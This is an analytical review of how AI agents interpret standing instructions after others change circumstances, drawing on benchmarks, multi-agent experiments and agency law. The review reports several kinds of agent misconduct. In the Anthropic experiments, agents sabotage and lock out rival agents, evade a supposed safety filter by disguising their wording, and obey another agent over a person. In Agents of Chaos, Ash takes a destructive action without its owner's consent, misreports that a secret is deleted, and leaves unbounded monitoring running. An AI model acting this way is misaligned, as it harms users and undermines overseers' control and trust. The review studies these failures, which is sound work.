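All nine models did badly when they had to discover changes for themselves. Their average score fell from 19.1% with no changes to 5.7% with relevant changes only, and to 4.0% when unrelated changes were added. A model's score with no changes didn't reliably predict its score with relevant ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 22.8% to 2.7%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 26.2% to 14.1%.

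The agents' query records help explain this. The models made between 72% and 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time. When there were no unrelated changes, agents looked up what a relevant change had affected in only 20.6% of the runs that reached one. They found every relevant change in 14.1% of all runs.

Even among those runs, only 43.1% ended with the right decision, although 76.7% reported the changes correctly. In 36.4%, the agent described the changes accurately and still chose wrongly. If such an agent wrote in its log that the housemate had bought milk, the household could easily assume that the agent had taken this into account when deciding whether to order more.

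An agent with a standing instruction may miss fewer changes than these figures suggest. The changes in LiveGeo happen within a single session, after the agent has done most of its looking, whereas an agent that wakes every Friday can look again each week. The second failure, drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts, is more worrying because a fresh start doesn't help with it.

Unrelated changes also matter. Among tasks that a model had completed with only relevant changes, the share it failed once unrelated changes were added rose from 42.1% to 75.0% as their number grew. Few runs had succeeded in the first place, so these percentages come from a small and unusual group. Still, a real household is full of changes that have nothing to do with milk, so a test with only relevant changes would make the agent's job too easy.

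### When the right response is to do nothing

Agents can also react when they shouldn't. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 monitoring tasks in June 2026, such as watching a share price and telling the user when it reaches $500. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out.

GPT-5.4 completed 75% of all the tasks when it had a tool that waited for a described condition, and 68% when it could only pause for a set time. Most of the gap came from the 20 tasks with no event, of which it passed 19 with the condition-based tool and 14 with the timed pause. In some of the failures, it recognised that nothing had happened but stopped early and reported that it hadn't found what it was looking for. A score for "noticing" therefore depends partly on the tools the model is given.

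Duplicate reports can tempt an agent to redo finished work. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with nine agents, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In the test, a main agent gives parts of a job to helper agents and keeps working while their reports come back. For each important report, the scoring criteria specify what the main agent should change, leave alone, avoid and check again. Half of the score depends on how the agent responded and half on the final outcome.

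The agents averaged between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100, and their worst result was 8.6, on duplicate and repeated messages. In one of these tasks, a message that a piece of work is finished arrives a second time after the main agent has already used that work, and the agent should leave things as they are. This task is probably the closest any of these benchmarks comes to the spare milk example.

But an agent also scored zero if it finished before the duplicate arrived, so we can't infer from the 8.6 how often agents repeated the work. The reports came from the main agent's own helpers, which are easier to interpret than a housemate with their own plans.

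### What the scores leave out

These tests mostly check whether the agent noticed a change and reached an answer the designers had fixed in advance. None of them was designed to find out how an agent interprets an instruction.

Benchmark designers try to remove ambiguity. In one task from Maldaner and colleagues, the agent should alert the user to any message about failures in a website's payment system. Some background messages mentioned problems on the checkout page, which might or might not have been payment system failures. Maldaner and colleagues considered this question outside the benchmark's scope and replaced the messages. Meng and colleagues likewise had reviewers look for ambiguous prompts. This makes sense for their purposes, since automatic scoring requires a right answer, but it removes the cases where several readings are possible.

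Gaia2 is a partial exception. One group of its scenarios tests whether the agent asks for clarification when a request is impossible, contradictory or ambiguous, and GPT-5 scored 51.9% on it. Recognising such a request is different from recognising a problem with one that was clear until someone else acted.

The scoring can also favor one reading even if nobody chose it. SimuHome checks scheduled requests by the state of the devices at the scheduled time, which suits the result reading. Gaia2 compares the agent's actions with a list, which is closer to the act reading. Suppose a housemate turns off the porch light at 10:58, so the agent does nothing at 11. The agent would pass a check on the light's state but fail a comparison with a list that includes "turn off the light".

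Another gap is that most of the changes aren't made by a person. In Ren and Zhang's tests a script edits the database, and in LiveGeo the city changes on a timetable. The agent has no reason to consider whether someone made the change on purpose or had the right to make it. Most of the changes are also to facts the job depends on, such as a phone number or a restaurant's opening hours. Few involve another person doing the agent's job first or undoing its work.

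Ding and colleagues noted in their June 2026 survey that tests of changing and conflicting information rarely involve real actions. Ren and Zhang partly fill that gap with tests that involve payments, messages and playlist edits. Researchers still rarely measure whether the agent understood what the instruction-giver wanted.

### A test of which reading the agent chose

A better test would use pairs of episodes that differ only in who made the change or why. Both episodes would have the same instruction, earlier runs and state of affairs when the agent wakes. The agent could learn the difference from a message, a log or a calendar entry. The table gives four possible pairs.

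| Instruction | What the agent finds both times | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order two litres of milk every Friday | Two litres in the fridge | A housemate bought them for everyone: stand down | The same housemate bought them to make yoghurt: order |
| Turn off the porch light at 11 every night | The light has been on since 10:55 | A housemate knocked the switch: turn it off | The same housemate is expecting a guest: leave it on |
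| Every Monday, remind each client whose invoice is unpaid | An email says payment is now due on the 30th | A colleague in accounts sent it: skip the reminder | The client sent it, and nobody has agreed: send the reminder |
| Pay £50 into the daughter's savings every month | £50 arrived yesterday | The father made this month's payment by hand: stand down | Her grandmother sent a gift: pay |

The milk and porch light pairs vary the reason but not the person, while the invoice and savings pairs vary the person. An agent that gets only the milk and porch light pairs right may be considering reasons but ignoring who has the authority to change an arrangement.

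The answers in the table are only plausible guesses. Before any agent sees the episodes, the testers would need to show them to people who give such instructions and ask what they would want. Pairs on which nearly everyone agrees could go into the main test. The rest could be used separately to test whether agents ask questions, since it would be unfair to mark an agent wrong where people disagree.

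The scoring should count both errors described earlier, repeating or overriding what someone else did and wrongly standing down. One simple measure is:

J = P(agent stands down | it should) − P(agent stands down | it should act)

Here P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. A perfect agent gets 1, an agent that always acts gets 0 − 0 = 0, and one that always stands down gets 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that ignores who made the change and why would behave the same way in both halves of each pair, so it would also score about 0. A plain success rate would give each of these last three agents 50%. The test would need to count questions to the user separately, or an agent could do well by asking every time.

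Each pair should run in two forms, as in LiveGeo. In one, the agent has to find the message or log entry itself, and in the other, the prompt includes it. If an agent does well only in the second form, it is failing to notice the change. If it does badly in both, it is probably misreading the instruction or reasoning badly about the change. To tell these apart, the testers could add a third form in which the instruction also states its purpose, such as "so that there's milk for breakfast".

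The test also needs some pairs in which the difference shouldn't matter, for example where the housemate has another name or bought the milk at another shop. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the answers within a pair will sometimes differ by chance. Running these pairs several times would show how often that happens.

Finally, each episode should continue for at least one more run in which nothing unusual happens. An agent that correctly leaves the porch light on for a guest on Tuesday could still make the mistake of leaving it on for the rest of the week.

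## What have agents done on meeting changes they did not make?

Agents often miss silent changes, as the ClawMark results showed. An agent that does notice another actor's change still has to work out who made it and why, and several accounts from 2026 describe what agents did at that point. Few of these accounts involve a standing instruction, so most of the parallels drawn here with the milk, the porch light and the invoices are inferences.

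### Three agents rewriting the same software

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment from August in which three copies of one Claude model worked on the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server). Each copy had to move the backend to a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*). Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the backend sat on a fourth that all three could change. At the start, none of them knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

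Three agents on a shared machine couldn't all succeed, so progress by one tended to undo the work of another. Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, rather than following different instructions someone had given them. It began to sabotage them while protecting its own work. Agents locked each other out of the machine, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code.

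The agents were wrong at first to assume they were under attack, but soon one began sabotage and the others really were. The later hours of an episode are therefore poor evidence of how agents interpret an innocent change, and the early escalation is better evidence.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one agent settled the matter by locking the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents gave up.
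- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, for example by standing down.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, the newest model named in the results, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours, while the two older models left dozens unresolved.

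The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, an agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated, and may use force sooner. In an office, a colleague locked out of the invoice spreadsheet all morning loses that time even if the agent later apologises.

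A truce between agents can also be a bad result for the people they work for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. In one, the Rust agent suggested a contest it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself in its reasoning not to look as if it had picked the measure to suit itself. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and gave up their tasks. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the agents, in a deal among themselves, dropped two of the three users' requests.

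In other truces, the agents apologised in notes stored with the code, removed what they had planted, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. This was probably the best ending available, since only the people who gave the instructions could say which language they wanted. A rule against undoing other people's work might have prevented much of the sabotage, but it wouldn't have settled which language to use.

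The experiment differs from the milk example in several ways. Each agent had a one-off task with a clear end, and the other actors were copies of the same model. The three goals were incompatible, whereas a housemate who buys milk usually makes the agent's job easier. The researchers had also given the agents administrator rights on the shared machine. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* describes the set-up as closer to a stress test, and argues that figures such as the 98% can't be used to estimate how often conflicts arise or how they end in ordinary use.

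To treat people more gently than other software, an agent has to know which it is dealing with, and at least one of the agents seems not to have known. A Mythos Preview agent reasoned that cutting off the other accounts would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues", then weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would make the system unusable.

### A conflict between agents with compatible goals

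Anthropic says that behaviour in real deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't identify the case. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published two months earlier, describes a similar incident that the company found while monitoring its internal use of the model. Several agents were solving mathematics problems. The software that launched them sometimes put them in the same working folder by accident, so they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to a service. Many of the agents shut down the programs of the agents they shared with and tried to protect their own from being shut down.

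These agents had no reason to fight over the answers, because one agent's solution didn't prevent another's. They competed only for what they shared. This kind of conflict can therefore arise without incompatible instructions, a finding the August experiment couldn't have produced.

Some of the agents also blamed the wrong cause. Another agent was shutting down their programs, but they concluded that a safety filter was doing it by scanning their reasoning for keywords, so they disguised their vocabulary. An agent that keeps finding the porch light on might similarly blame a faulty switch when a housemate is turning it on for guests.

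This is a first-hand report from the developer, but it covers a single incident in a set-up that Anthropic calls slightly broken. The company's monitoring found such conflicts even more rarely than other problems that appeared in under 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs. That figure doesn't measure how often agents conflict when they share a folder, because the monitoring also covered agents that weren't sharing one.

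The same monitoring caught a helper agent citing an instruction from its supervising agent as permission to edit a running job. A person had already told both agents not to edit the job, and both had acknowledged this. If an agent accepts another agent's word over a person's, a housemate's assistant could cancel the milk order without the housemate having asked for that.

### Doing the same work twice

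Agents can also get in each other's way without any hostility. Anthropic describes a software project in which many agents worked in parallel. The work went smoothly while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), which was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

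This case resembles the spare milk more closely than the sabotage does. The agents each did the same job, and their versions then replaced one another. The developer reported this directly, so there is little reason to doubt that it happened. The most likely cause is that the agents did not account for one another's fixes. They probably understood the instruction well enough, since anyone would have wanted a single agent to fix the bug.

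Agents built on the same model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in a code project) with the same name. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117 jobs.

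A second agent is a poor safeguard when it is likely to make the same mistake as the first. Suppose two housemates each schedule the same milk order with agents based on the same model. Both agents will probably order if they check an empty fridge at the same moment, but both may decide not to order if they see a note saying that the other housemate usually buys the milk.

Some newer models avoid conflicts by working separately. In the 12-hour game-building tests, groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively. Few were accepted, and the agents abandoned many that conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted by rarely editing files that others had written. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared files and got their changes accepted. Working separately is possible when there are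 enough files to go round, but people and agents in a household usually have to share one fridge and one porch light.

### Recurring jobs in a shared laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran around the clock. For two weeks in February, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, with either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and had their own email accounts, long-term memory and access to a chat server. Each agent had an owner, but other people could message it.

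One agent had effectively a standing instruction to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to emails it had already answered. Shapira and colleagues attributed this to the lack of a stopping condition. They took several days to get the instruction right. They first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking its replies, and finally restricted it to unread emails.

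The cause was partly how the agent read the instruction and partly a change it missed. Hardly anyone would call a second reply to the same email "appropriate", so the instruction ruled it out. But an agent can apply that instruction properly only if it checks whether anyone, including itself, has already replied. The incident is stronger evidence about everyday use than most of the study, because it happened while the researchers were setting up the agents and nobody was trying to cause a failure.

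The repair creates a risk of the opposite error. If the owner opens an email on a phone and decides to deal with it later, the email is no longer unread, so the agent will skip it. Shapira and colleagues don't report this happening, but it follows from the rule, which uses whether someone has opened a message to judge whether someone has answered it.

The researchers also tested whether agents could get stuck in loops. One told an agent called Ash to search for files with recent edits, and to repeat the search until there were no new edits. Ash turned up a single file, waited about three minutes and stopped. The researcher then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that file for staleness. Ash set up two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly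 listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the two programs running.

Only the first request had a stopping point. Ash in effect treated the second as a request for upkeep with no end date, without asking whether the researcher wanted permanent monitoring.

In another test, two agents were each told to reply to whatever the other posted. Each reply triggered another for about an hour, until the agents shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Two household instructions could trigger each other in the same way. If one agent must turn the porch light off whenever it is on, and another must turn it on whenever it is off, the light will keep switching on and off until someone intervenes, even though neither agent has misread its instruction.

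An agent called Flux saw its earlier chat messages, which carried its own user ID, and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It took about six minutes to sort this out. An agent that fails to recognise its own actions in this way might switch the porch light on or off, later assume a housemate did it, and leave the light alone out of deference to them.

Some failures had nothing to do with the agents' judgment. Scheduled jobs often didn't run until an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February fixed the fault. A household that finds itself without milk can't tell whether the job never started or the agent decided not to act.

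### Requests from people other than the owner

The agents in this study did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. They ran commands and transferred and created files, even when the request had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner. They refused some requests. For example, one agent became suspicious when a researcher asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner, and declined.

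In one case, a researcher wanted Ash to delete an email containing a secret she had shared with it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it said it could reset its whole email set-up instead. She approved, and approved again when Ash checked. Ash then wiped the set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner had to reinstall the email software by hand, and found the email still in the online mailbox.

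Ash asked before taking a drastic step, but it asked the person who wanted the step taken. The owner, who stood to lose the email access, had no say. A household agent could make the same mistake by asking the housemate who wants the milk order cancelled whether to cancel it.

Another researcher demanded that Ash leave the chat server, and Ash agreed. More than an hour later, the owner said it could stay, and Ash complied at once. Ash evidently gave the owner's word more weight once the owner spoke, but until then it had treated an outsider's demand as enough reason to stop serving everyone, including the owner. People who give standing instructions are silent most of the time, so an agent that gives in to others whenever its owner is absent could drop an instruction after one complaint.

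Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and these cases prove that such failures can happen. They didn't try to estimate how often. Their set-up also went against OpenClaw's advice that its agents aren't meant for several users. But that advice is hard to follow in a shared flat, where a housemate may be able to speak to the agent whether or not anyone planned it.

### Duplicate messages and double runs

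If a client gets the same invoice reminder twice, the agent may have misread its instruction or overlooked the first reminder, or the software around the agent may have sent one reminder twice. Maintainers and users have reported cases where the software sent duplicates.

OpenClaw's *fix(cron): prevent duplicate proactive delivery on transient retry* corrects the code that delivers scheduled messages. The software retries when a delivery seems to fail, but the first attempt could succeed after the software had already recorded it as a failure. The failed entry would then stay in a queue, and the software would send the message again at the next restart. The correction keeps these attempts out of the queue. This is strong evidence of a software fault, because the developers traced the mechanism and changed the code, but it doesn't show how many people received duplicates. A client could have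 received two reminders even if the model had correctly decided to send one.

A weaker source, a third-party blog at arfak.pages.dev, describes how OpenClaw handles a model that repeats itself. The software drops a periodic message if its text matches the last one and less than 24 hours have passed. The blog calls such repeats a common failure but gives no figures. Its example is a model that produces the same "good morning" message because nothing has changed since its last check. The filter compares only the text, so a reworded repeat would get through, and a second alert about a new event could be dropped if its wording matched the first. The software also loses its record of the last message when it restarts.

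Software was running scheduled jobs twice before AI agents existed. In *OpenHAB3 Time cron Rule Trigger Issue*, a user of the home automation program openHAB reported in 2021 that an hourly rule ran twice on two or three occasions a day. The user had pairs of messages with consecutive numbers and the same timestamp. This is one person's report and doesn't establish the cause, but a misread instruction is unlikely because the program followed a fixed rule and involved no language model. The consequences of a double run depend on the job, since turning off a porch light twice is harmless but ordering milk twice leaves the household with twice as much as it wanted.

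## How do people and the law of agency read an old instruction in new circumstances?

*From the Bottom Up* (Greenawalt, 1997) studies informal standing instructions that people follow in changing circumstances, such as those that parents give nannies or coaches give players. Greenawalt, a law professor, hoped to learn something about how to read statutes, but nearly all of the article concerns ordinary life. He describes situations and considers how the people involved would see them after some reflection. He didn't survey anyone and accepts that readers may disagree with his verdicts, so the article is better evidence of which considerations matter than of what most people would decide.

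### Georgia's instruction to Kent

The main example is a story that another legal scholar, William Eskridge, adapted from a 19th-century book. Georgia is leaving her children with Kent, her housekeeper, while she is away and hard to reach. She tells him to "fetch soupmeat every Monday from Store X", a standing instruction much like the milk order.

For several Mondays, Kent does what she asked. Then Store X burns down, so he goes to Store Y instead and follows the rest of her instruction. If Store Y is similar in all the ways that matter, Greenawalt thinks Kent is still carrying out the instruction.

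Some months later, Georgia writes that she is worried about the children's cholesterol and wants Kent to buy apples, bran and oranges. She doesn't mention soup meat, but the butcher tells Kent that it has more cholesterol than anything else in the store, and Kent switches from beef to chicken.

Greenawalt thinks the reason for this supplementary directive matters more than its terms, since Kent could follow the terms by buying the fruit and still go on buying beef. Before switching to chicken soup, Kent has to make two judgments. The first is whether Georgia wants him to keep buying beef, as her silence might suggest, since she could have told him to stop. He concludes that she probably didn't know how much cholesterol beef contains. The second is whether chicken soup is about as nourishing. An agent that simply matched "cholesterol" in the letter to "beef" on the shopping list would have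 made neither judgment.

If Georgia and Kent had always taken "soupmeat" to mean beef, Kent is no longer complying with her first instruction, because beef is still on sale and he is choosing not to buy it. Greenawalt describes him as following the spirit of the instruction.

Finally, the city introduces rationing. Kent decides that meat is now an extravagance and buys other food. Greenawalt thinks it is more accurate here to say that the instruction has lost its force, because it no longer influences what Kent buys. When he bought chicken, Georgia's instruction was still the reason he put any meat in the soup.

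When conditions change, a person may therefore keep following an instruction but not in every detail, serve its spirit while departing from its terms, or treat it as no longer in force. Greenawalt admits that the boundaries between these responses are blurred. For example, Store X might stay open but deteriorate under new managers. Kent could still shop there, but it would no longer be the store that Georgia had in mind.

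### How much Kent should decide for himself

Suppose Store Z could also replace Store X. Kent is fairly sure that Georgia would prefer Store Y, because it is a pleasant place to shop and this gives her confidence in the meat. He believes the meat is actually better at Store Z. Greenawalt says Kent's choice depends on at least four variables:

- how specific Georgia's words were
- how confident Kent is in his own judgment compared with hers
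- what they both understand about which of them knows more
- how much difference Kent thinks the choice makes to Georgia's basic aims.

Wishes that Georgia implied in the instruction usually count for more than wishes she expressed at another time, which count for more than wishes she never expressed. If she had always sent Kent to Store Y when Store X was closed, he might take "Store X" as shorthand for "Store X, or failing that Store Y". If she had never mentioned Store Y or Store Z, he wouldn't be disobeying her by going to Store Z, even if he guessed she would have preferred Store Y.

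The more a subordinate and their superior both recognise the subordinate as the expert, the more freedom the subordinate has on points that the instruction leaves open. Greenawalt recalls a summer job on clay tennis courts, where he had no basis for trusting his own opinion over his supervisor's. Someone who looks after a suburban garden, by contrast, may know more than the owner who gives the orders. An AI agent can be in both positions at once, because it may know more than the household about grocery prices and much less about who is coming to breakfast.

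Kent's freedom also grows the longer Georgia is away. His guesses about her wishes become less reliable, he learns things about the children that she doesn't know, and both of them may come to see raising the children as more his job than hers. Most of this doesn't carry over to the milk order, because the person who scheduled it usually still lives in the flat and can change it. An agent that has heard nothing for a year shouldn't assume it is now in charge of the household's milk, though it has some reason to doubt that the old instruction still reflects what people want.

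### Different meanings, and acting on the less likely one

Greenawalt doubts that an instruction has a single meaning. On one account he considers, its meaning is the recipient's best possible estimate of the speaker's intention, given the information available when acting. The same instruction could then mean different things to the same person on different occasions, even if nothing in the outside world had changed. If the instruction-giver remarks in March that the fridge is full of old milk, the agent has a reason to read the instruction differently in April. It doesn't have to choose one of the four readings on the first Friday and keep it for good.

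It is sometimes wiser to act on the less likely intention. Suppose Georgia writes that Kent should shop on Monday, but he has usually shopped on Tuesdays and knows that she often confuses days of the week. He thinks there is a 55% chance that she meant Tuesday and a 45% chance that she meant Monday. Greenawalt suggests that Kent might reasonably shop on Monday anyway. If she meant Tuesday, she will probably accept that the mistake was hers, but if he shops on Tuesday and she meant Monday, she may resent him for second-guessing her.

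Greenawalt gives no formula, but part of this reasoning is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that the instruction-giver wants something other than what the words call for. Let L be the cost of wrongly following the words, and D the cost of wrongly departing from them. Following the words has the lower expected cost when:

p × L < (1 − p) × D

If p is 0.55, this holds when D is more than about 1.22 times L. The agent would need a way to estimate p, a problem studied in formal models of how to infer a person's purpose.

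An agent deciding how to read an instruction should weigh more than the risk of a scolding. Greenawalt notes that the prudent choice for Kent may not be the best one for Georgia, and that if the matter were very important, Kent might serve her best by risking her anger. An AI agent trained mainly to avoid its user's complaints could follow the instruction's words too often because they provide a ready excuse.

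Coordination is another reason to set aside a private insight. In one of Greenawalt's examples, a basketball coach shouts the number of a play, and only Cheryl, who has played for this coach before, realises that the coach mixed up the numbers and meant a better play. Cheryl should still run the announced play, because her teammates will. Similarly, if everyone in a flat expects milk on Friday and plans around it, an agent that suspects the instruction-giver meant Thursday should still order it for Friday. This argument is weaker in a home than on a basketball court, because housemates usually have time to talk and Greenawalt's players don't.

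### The common-law rule

In agency law, a human agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. The principal corresponds to the instruction-giver. Kleinberger (2011) states that a machine or computer program can't be a legal agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The rules of agency therefore apply to people and don't bind AI systems. They are still a useful model because courts have long had to decide what one person may do on another's behalf after circumstances change.

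The Restatement (Third) of Agency summarizes American common-law rules and is written by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Under Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a human agent may do what the principal has expressly or implicitly called for, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. The scope of this authority depends on how the human agent reasonably understands the principal's words and objectives "when the agent determines how to act". The agent may therefore have to read a January instruction differently in June.

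If a human agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction is read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret it in context. That context includes the circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's duty to act loyally for the principal.

The principal's objectives can extend or limit what an instruction authorizes. In one of Open Casebook's examples, someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, although nobody mentioned it. In another, Paul hires Adam to sign contracts for first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied Paul at school, slips in a clause that would send Paul's claims over the bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign that contract, even though it is for the kind of books Paul hired him to buy.

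*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) explains why the law interprets instructions as of the time the agent acts. DeMott, who served as Reporter for the Restatement, describes a human agent as an extension of the principal. The principal can send new instructions at any time, and the human agent must read existing ones in light of what the principal wants now. This role differs from that of someone who must decide what would be best for another person.

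DeMott's account gives the human agent less independence than Greenawalt gives Kent. It is probably the better model for AI agents in this respect, because an agent following it would work out what the instruction-giver wants now without also deciding what is good for that person. If the instruction-giver wants full-fat milk against a doctor's advice, the agent should order it.

Section 2.02 concerns what a human agent has authority to do, but the duty to order the milk comes from section 8.09. That section, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), requires human agents to comply with all lawful instructions from the principal. An agent that followed this model couldn't skip the order merely because it thought the milk would be wasted. It would need good grounds to believe that the instruction, properly read, didn't call for an order that week.

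FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* includes a provision that lets a human agent disobey instructions when doing so is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate with the principal. A good guess about the principal's interests is therefore not enough if the agent had time to call.

### When authority ends

Section 3.09 deals with changes so great that the human agent should stop acting. Authority ends when the human agent "should reasonably conclude" from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to the action. The word "should" means that a human agent can't ignore an obvious sign and then claim not to have known. But a human agent can't draw conclusions from a phone call that nobody mentioned to them.

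Some older cases are harsher about changes the agent hasn't heard of. In the Minnesota case *Ahern v. Baker*, a landowner separately authorised Wheeler and Fairchild to sell the same property on 9 September 1884, and Wheeler sold it that day. The next day Fairchild, who hadn't heard about the sale, agreed to sell the land to someone else. The second buyer sued the owner for breach of contract, but in 1885 Judge Vanderburgh held that Wheeler's sale had ended Fairchild's authority.

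Bishop (1903) followed that decision in the Iowa case *White Hoskins v. Benton*, while wrongly describing the earlier case as a dispute over commission. In the Iowa case, which was about commission, an owner sold his land one evening and his brokers found a buyer the next morning. The brokers knew that the owner and other brokers were also looking for buyers. Bishop ruled that the owner owed them nothing. Bishop left open whether brokers could claim for work they did after a sale but before hearing of it.

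These rulings are close to the done-by-anyone reading, since one person's success ended the job for everybody. But the courts were deciding who bore a loss, and they didn't find that Fairchild or the brokers had behaved badly. Similarly, a housemate's purchase may make Friday's order unnecessary without making it unreasonable for an AI agent that doesn't know about the purchase to place the order.

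The law isn't uniform on whether a change counts when the agent hasn't been notified of it. Under the Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate agency*, events such as the extinction of the agency's subject end the agency only for people who have notice of them. Under the Restatement, a principal's decision to revoke authority likewise takes effect only when the human agent has notice of it.

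An agent's authority can also end because the job is done. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Termination — power of attorney or agent authority*, a power of attorney (a document authorising one person to act for another) ends when its purpose is accomplished. The owner in Minnesota could sell his land only once, so the first sale finished the job. The milk order repeats every Friday, so a housemate who buys two litres can complete only that week's order.

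### Should the agent simply follow the words?

One argument for a literal reading is that it makes the agent predictable. If an agent always orders exactly what the instruction says, the person who wrote it knows what will arrive. Other people may also rely on the agent following its instructions exactly. If it has been told to send a reminder to every client with an unpaid invoice, a finance manager might assume that they have all had one and start collection proceedings.

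An agent may also misjudge an instruction's purpose. In the LiveGeo tests, agents often described the changes accurately and still made the wrong decision. An agent that follows the literal wording has fewer chances to make this kind of mistake.

Sometimes the person who gave an order knows something that the people following it don't. Suppose a commander orders a patrol to stay off a bridge that looks sound. The soldiers might decide that the order no longer serves a purpose, when the commander knows that the bridge is mined. Similarly, an agent that sees two litres in the fridge might not know that the person who instructed it has invited six people to breakfast.

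This is a good reason for caution, but with a standing instruction the agent may have newer information. The person who wrote the instruction months ago may not know what the housemate bought yesterday. Deferring to the instruction-giver because they know more makes sense only on the points where they do.

Following an instruction's exact words can also be less predictable than it sounds. The housemate who has never seen the instruction can't use its wording to predict what the agent will do. Even people who have seen it may not expect the agent to follow it literally, because people constantly give orders without spelling out the exceptions. In Greenawalt's example, a parent who sends a child to their room for fifteen minutes doesn't want the child to stay there if a bear comes in through the window.

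A literal reading may not settle the matter either. Suppose the owner of a menagerie tells a human agent to buy no more horses, and someone then offers the human agent a pair of zebras. The words arguably allow the purchase. If the owner gave the instruction because the stables are full, zebras are unwelcome too. But if the reason was that visitors are bored with horses, zebras may be just what the menagerie needs. The human agent has to know the reason for the instruction to choose well.

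Reliance by others is a better argument, but someone who reads an instruction for its purpose can take that reliance into account. Cheryl runs the announced play because she wants the team to succeed, which is also what the coach wants. An agent can likewise send a reminder partly because the finance manager is counting on it.

The risk of error remains the strongest argument for literal reading, especially given how current agents perform. It justifies following the words when the evidence against them is weak, but is much less persuasive when the housemate has written "I've bought this week's milk for everyone". Greenawalt imagines Georgia telling Kent to do what she says "unless you are sure I've misstated my purposes". He also allows for a middle position, in which an authority's opinion counts as a reason in itself but yields to extremely strong reasons. A similar approach seems right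 for most standing instructions, where the agent starts from the words and needs better evidence to depart from them the more serious a mistake would be.

### The milk and the invoice

On a literal reading, the agent orders two litres on Friday whatever the housemate has bought. On Greenawalt's approach, this case is more like the rationing than the fire at Store X, because nothing prevents the agent from placing the order. If the instruction-giver only wanted the household to have milk and there is already enough, the instruction does not apply that week.

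How sure the agent must be before it skips the order depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose running out of milk is three times as bad as having two spare litres. By the formula above, the agent should order unless it is more than 75% sure that the instruction-giver would want it to stand down. Two litres in the order history might not make it that sure if the housemate often makes yoghurt, but a message saying that the milk is for everyone would.

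Under sections 2.02 and 3.09, what the agent should do depends heavily on what it has notice of. If the housemate used the shared grocery account, the agent can see the purchase and should take it into account. If the housemate paid cash and the agent can't see into the fridge, it is reasonable to order. Under the reasoning in *Ahern v. Baker*, the cash purchase might have completed that week's task even without the agent's knowledge, but the comparison is loose because nobody had asked the housemate to buy milk.

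In the invoice case, the agent following the literal reading sends the reminder because the spreadsheet lists the invoice as unpaid. Greenawalt's approach and the Restatement lead to the same result if the phone call leaves no record, because neither requires anyone to act on facts they have no way of knowing.

Suppose the colleague mentions the extension in an email that the agent can read. The email resembles Georgia's letter about cholesterol because it gives a reason to stop the reminders without mentioning them. The agent should consider whether the firm might still want to send something, such as a polite note with the new date. That note would serve the spirit of the instruction, while the usual demand would contradict the colleague's promise.

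Georgia, however, wrote both of her instructions herself, whereas the colleague didn't write the agent's instruction. Section 8.09 requires human agents to obey the principal and "persons designated by the principal". If the instruction-giver has put the colleague in charge of payment terms, the agent should treat the extension as settled. If the agent hears about the extension only from the client, it has much weaker evidence that anyone agreed to it.

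The relative harm of each mistake may also differ from the milk case. An unjustified demand annoys a client and makes the colleague look unreliable, whereas a reminder sent a day late usually does little harm. The agent normally has time to contact the instruction-giver, so an agent following California's rule would have no excuse for quietly disobeying, though asking every Monday would have its own drawbacks.

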